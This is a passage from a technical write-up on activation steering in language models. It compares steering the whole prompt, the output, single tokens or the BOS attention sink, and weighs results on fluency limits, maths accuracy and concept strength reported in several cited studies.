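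The role of the attention sink is less clear. In the base version of this model, the first token receives about 71% of attention on average, so it is probably a focus token in most heads. In heads where it receives more than 80%, it is the only focus token. If the focus tokens lose attention there, the head could be attending more to the rest of the text, not less. The published figures don't separate the first token from the rest of the text, so some of the correction's benefit may come from keeping the sink in place. Repeating the measurement without the first position would show how much.

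In the same comparison, maths accuracy was only 14.0% with contrastive activation addition, which Luo and colleagues applied in every layer. Panickssery and colleagues steered one layer at a time and found little change on MMLU, so the loss of capability depends on the number of steered layers as well as the number of tokens.

Query steering is also easier to analyse than the usual method, which adds a vector to the residual stream and so affects queries, keys, values and the feed-forward blocks together. Bao and colleagues examined how the usual method changes attention in Gemma2-2B on the prompt "How can I make a cake?", using vectors that add references to dates and publications. Steering the prompt and the whole response sharply reduced attention among the words of the instruction, while steering four prompt tokens left the pattern close to normal. This is consistent with the evidence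 above, but it covers only one prompt and one concept.

### How much strength each position tolerates

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the steering strength at which most outputs start to break down into nonsense or heavy repetition. They used ordinary difference vectors and limited outputs to 32 tokens.

| Steered tokens | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
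|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

Gao and colleagues chose these round numbers to set the range for other experiments, so only the large differences mean much. Surprisingly, steering all output tokens has the same limit as steering a single prompt token, so the number of steered tokens can't explain why the limit for the whole prompt is so low. A 20-token prompt steered at strength 5 receives 100 units of the vector in total, while a 32-token response steered at strength 50 receives 1,600.

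A more likely cause is damage to the model's representation of the question. Adding a large vector to every prompt token leaves little information about the original words in the keys and values that later tokens attend to. Adding the vector only to the last prompt token or the output tokens leaves the rest of the question intact, so the model can still attend to it.

Damage to the attention sink is another possible cause. Gao and colleagues describe adding the vector to "every token within the input prompt", which would include BOS if they used the models' normal input format. They don't mention BOS separately, so we can't be sure from their description that they steered it.

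Even if they did, the sink is unlikely to explain the limit in LLaMA2-7B. The steered layers were 16 and 24, where the first token has massive activations and a norm of at least 3,044. Suppose the steering vector has a norm of 25, like an ordinary token's state, and is at right angles to the states it changes. At strength 5, it turns an ordinary token's state by 79 degrees but the first token's by only 2.4. Steering would therefore disrupt the model's representation of the question at a much lower strength than it would disrupt the sink. This calculation doesn't apply to Gemma, where first-token norms follow a different pattern. Steering all prompt tokens except the first and measuring the limit again would test the explanation in both models.

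### Whether steering methods leave out BOS

Contrastive activation addition leaves BOS unchanged because it doesn't edit any part of the prompt. Its choice of positions is based on how general the vector is, not on the sink. Activation addition also leaves BOS unchanged, because the activations from its two prompts cancel there. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that inference-time intervention, an early method for making answers more truthful, adds its vector at all positions.

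Bao and colleagues number the prompt tokens from 1, but their definition doesn't specify whether BOS is token 1. If it is, steering the first two tokens of a Gemma prompt edits BOS and a formatting marker, but none of the user's words. These examples don't show that methods generally leave out BOS on purpose. Where a method does skip it, the stated reasons are different.

Leaving BOS out of the edit would also protect it only partly, because BOS would keep its own state but could still lose more than half of its attention. Luo and colleagues prove that if the same vector enters the attention block's input at every position, the change in the keys doesn't affect the attention weights, because it shifts all scores equally. (The proof leaves out rotary position encoding, which would make the change vary with distance.) This no longer holds if BOS is left out. If the scores of all the other tokens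 rise by 2 while the BOS score stays the same, the effect is the same as lowering the BOS score by 2, which cuts a sink's share of attention from 0.80 to 0.35, as in the earlier example.

The same should happen when someone adds a vector to the residual stream at every position, including BOS. In models with massive activations, these activations keep the first token's normalised state nearly fixed in the middle layers while the other tokens' states change. Leaving out BOS should therefore make little difference in those layers. It matters more for methods that add the vector after normalisation, where massive activations don't limit the vector's effect on the first token.

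### Choosing a part of the prompt

Steering a whole prompt may be unnecessary even when its strength is safe. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct six worked maths problems in English, followed by a question in another language. Their vector is the average difference between the model's states for parallel texts in the two languages. They added it to different parts of the prompt, with these accuracies:

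| Steered tokens | Average of 12 languages | German | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 66.7% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| English examples | 64.8% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| One token after the examples | 63.2% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 61.9% |
| Question | 63.9% | 69.0% | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Entire prompt | 63.7% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

Steering the English examples worked best on average, which makes sense because the question is already in the target language. But the best choice varied by language. For German it was the examples, for French the entire prompt, and for Bengali the single token. For Spanish, every choice did worse than no steering.

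Much of this variation could be chance. The scores move in steps of 1.19 points, which corresponds to 84 questions per language, so the single token beat the examples in Bengali by one correct answer. Across all 12 languages, the best and worst positions differ by 16 answers out of 1,008. Kirtane and Huang also chose the layer and strength separately for each language and position, using a small validation set. The results are too close to rank the four positions reliably, but they are not evidence that steering the entire prompt is better than steering part of it. Steering the single token produced an average gain more than half as large as the best position's.

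### When a repeated push helps

The clearest case for steering every token comes from prompts that oppose the vector. Bao and colleagues rewrote instructions to tell the model to avoid the concept the vector promotes. For a vector about night-time, they took a request for places to visit in November and added an instruction to avoid references to the night. The table gives overall scores from 0 to 2, which combine the concept, the user's request and fluency. Full steering here covers both the prompt and the response.

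| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full steering | 0.737 | 0.847 | 0.925 |
| Full steering at 80% strength | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.716 |
| Full steering at 50% strength | 0.049 | 0.171 | 0.141 |
| Four prompt tokens | 0.457 | 0.601 | 0.775 |
| Prompting | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

Full steering resisted the contrary instruction best in all three models. Every new token can attend to that instruction, and full steering counteracts it by steering each new token too. But this requires full strength, which ruined Qwen's school maths. Halving the strength restored most of that ability but almost eliminated the resistance. Steering four prompt tokens preserved about as much maths ability as halving the strength did, and kept most of the resistance. Full steering is therefore the better choice only if the concept matters more than the model's other abilities.

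Long prompts are a second case, at least for smaller models. Bao and colleagues measured how well the output expressed the steered concept when the prompt contained about 1,000 tokens of maths problems. In Gemma2-2B, the concept score was 1.42 with full steering and 0.36 when only four prompt tokens were steered; in Gemma2-9B, the scores were 1.35 and 0.61. Four tokens are a small part of such a prompt, so later tokens may attend to them too little. The vectors may also suit short prompts better, since the prompts in one of the main tests averaged only 13 to 21 tokens.

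In Qwen2.5-32B, the gap was much smaller (1.28 against 1.02), and the four-token method had the higher overall score (1.08 against 0.90) because its answers followed the user's request far better.

Steering every position doesn't guarantee control over long prompts either. Luo and colleagues steered LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct to put its whole answer in quotation marks while it looked up a fact hidden in a long text. With the ordinary query vector, the share of answers in quotation marks fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000, and the share of correct facts fell from 99.5% to 72.6%. With the corrected vector, 71.6% of answers at 16,000 tokens were in quotation marks and 88.2% of facts were correct. Much of the failure at that length came from the vector's direction, which repeating the vector would not fix.

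It is also hard to test whether a behaviour needs full steering, because the vector's direction can depend on which positions are steered. When Bao and colleagues trained one vector for full steering and another for four prompt tokens, the two vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.25. If a vector trained for full steering fails when applied at only a few positions, a different vector may still produce the behaviour at those positions.
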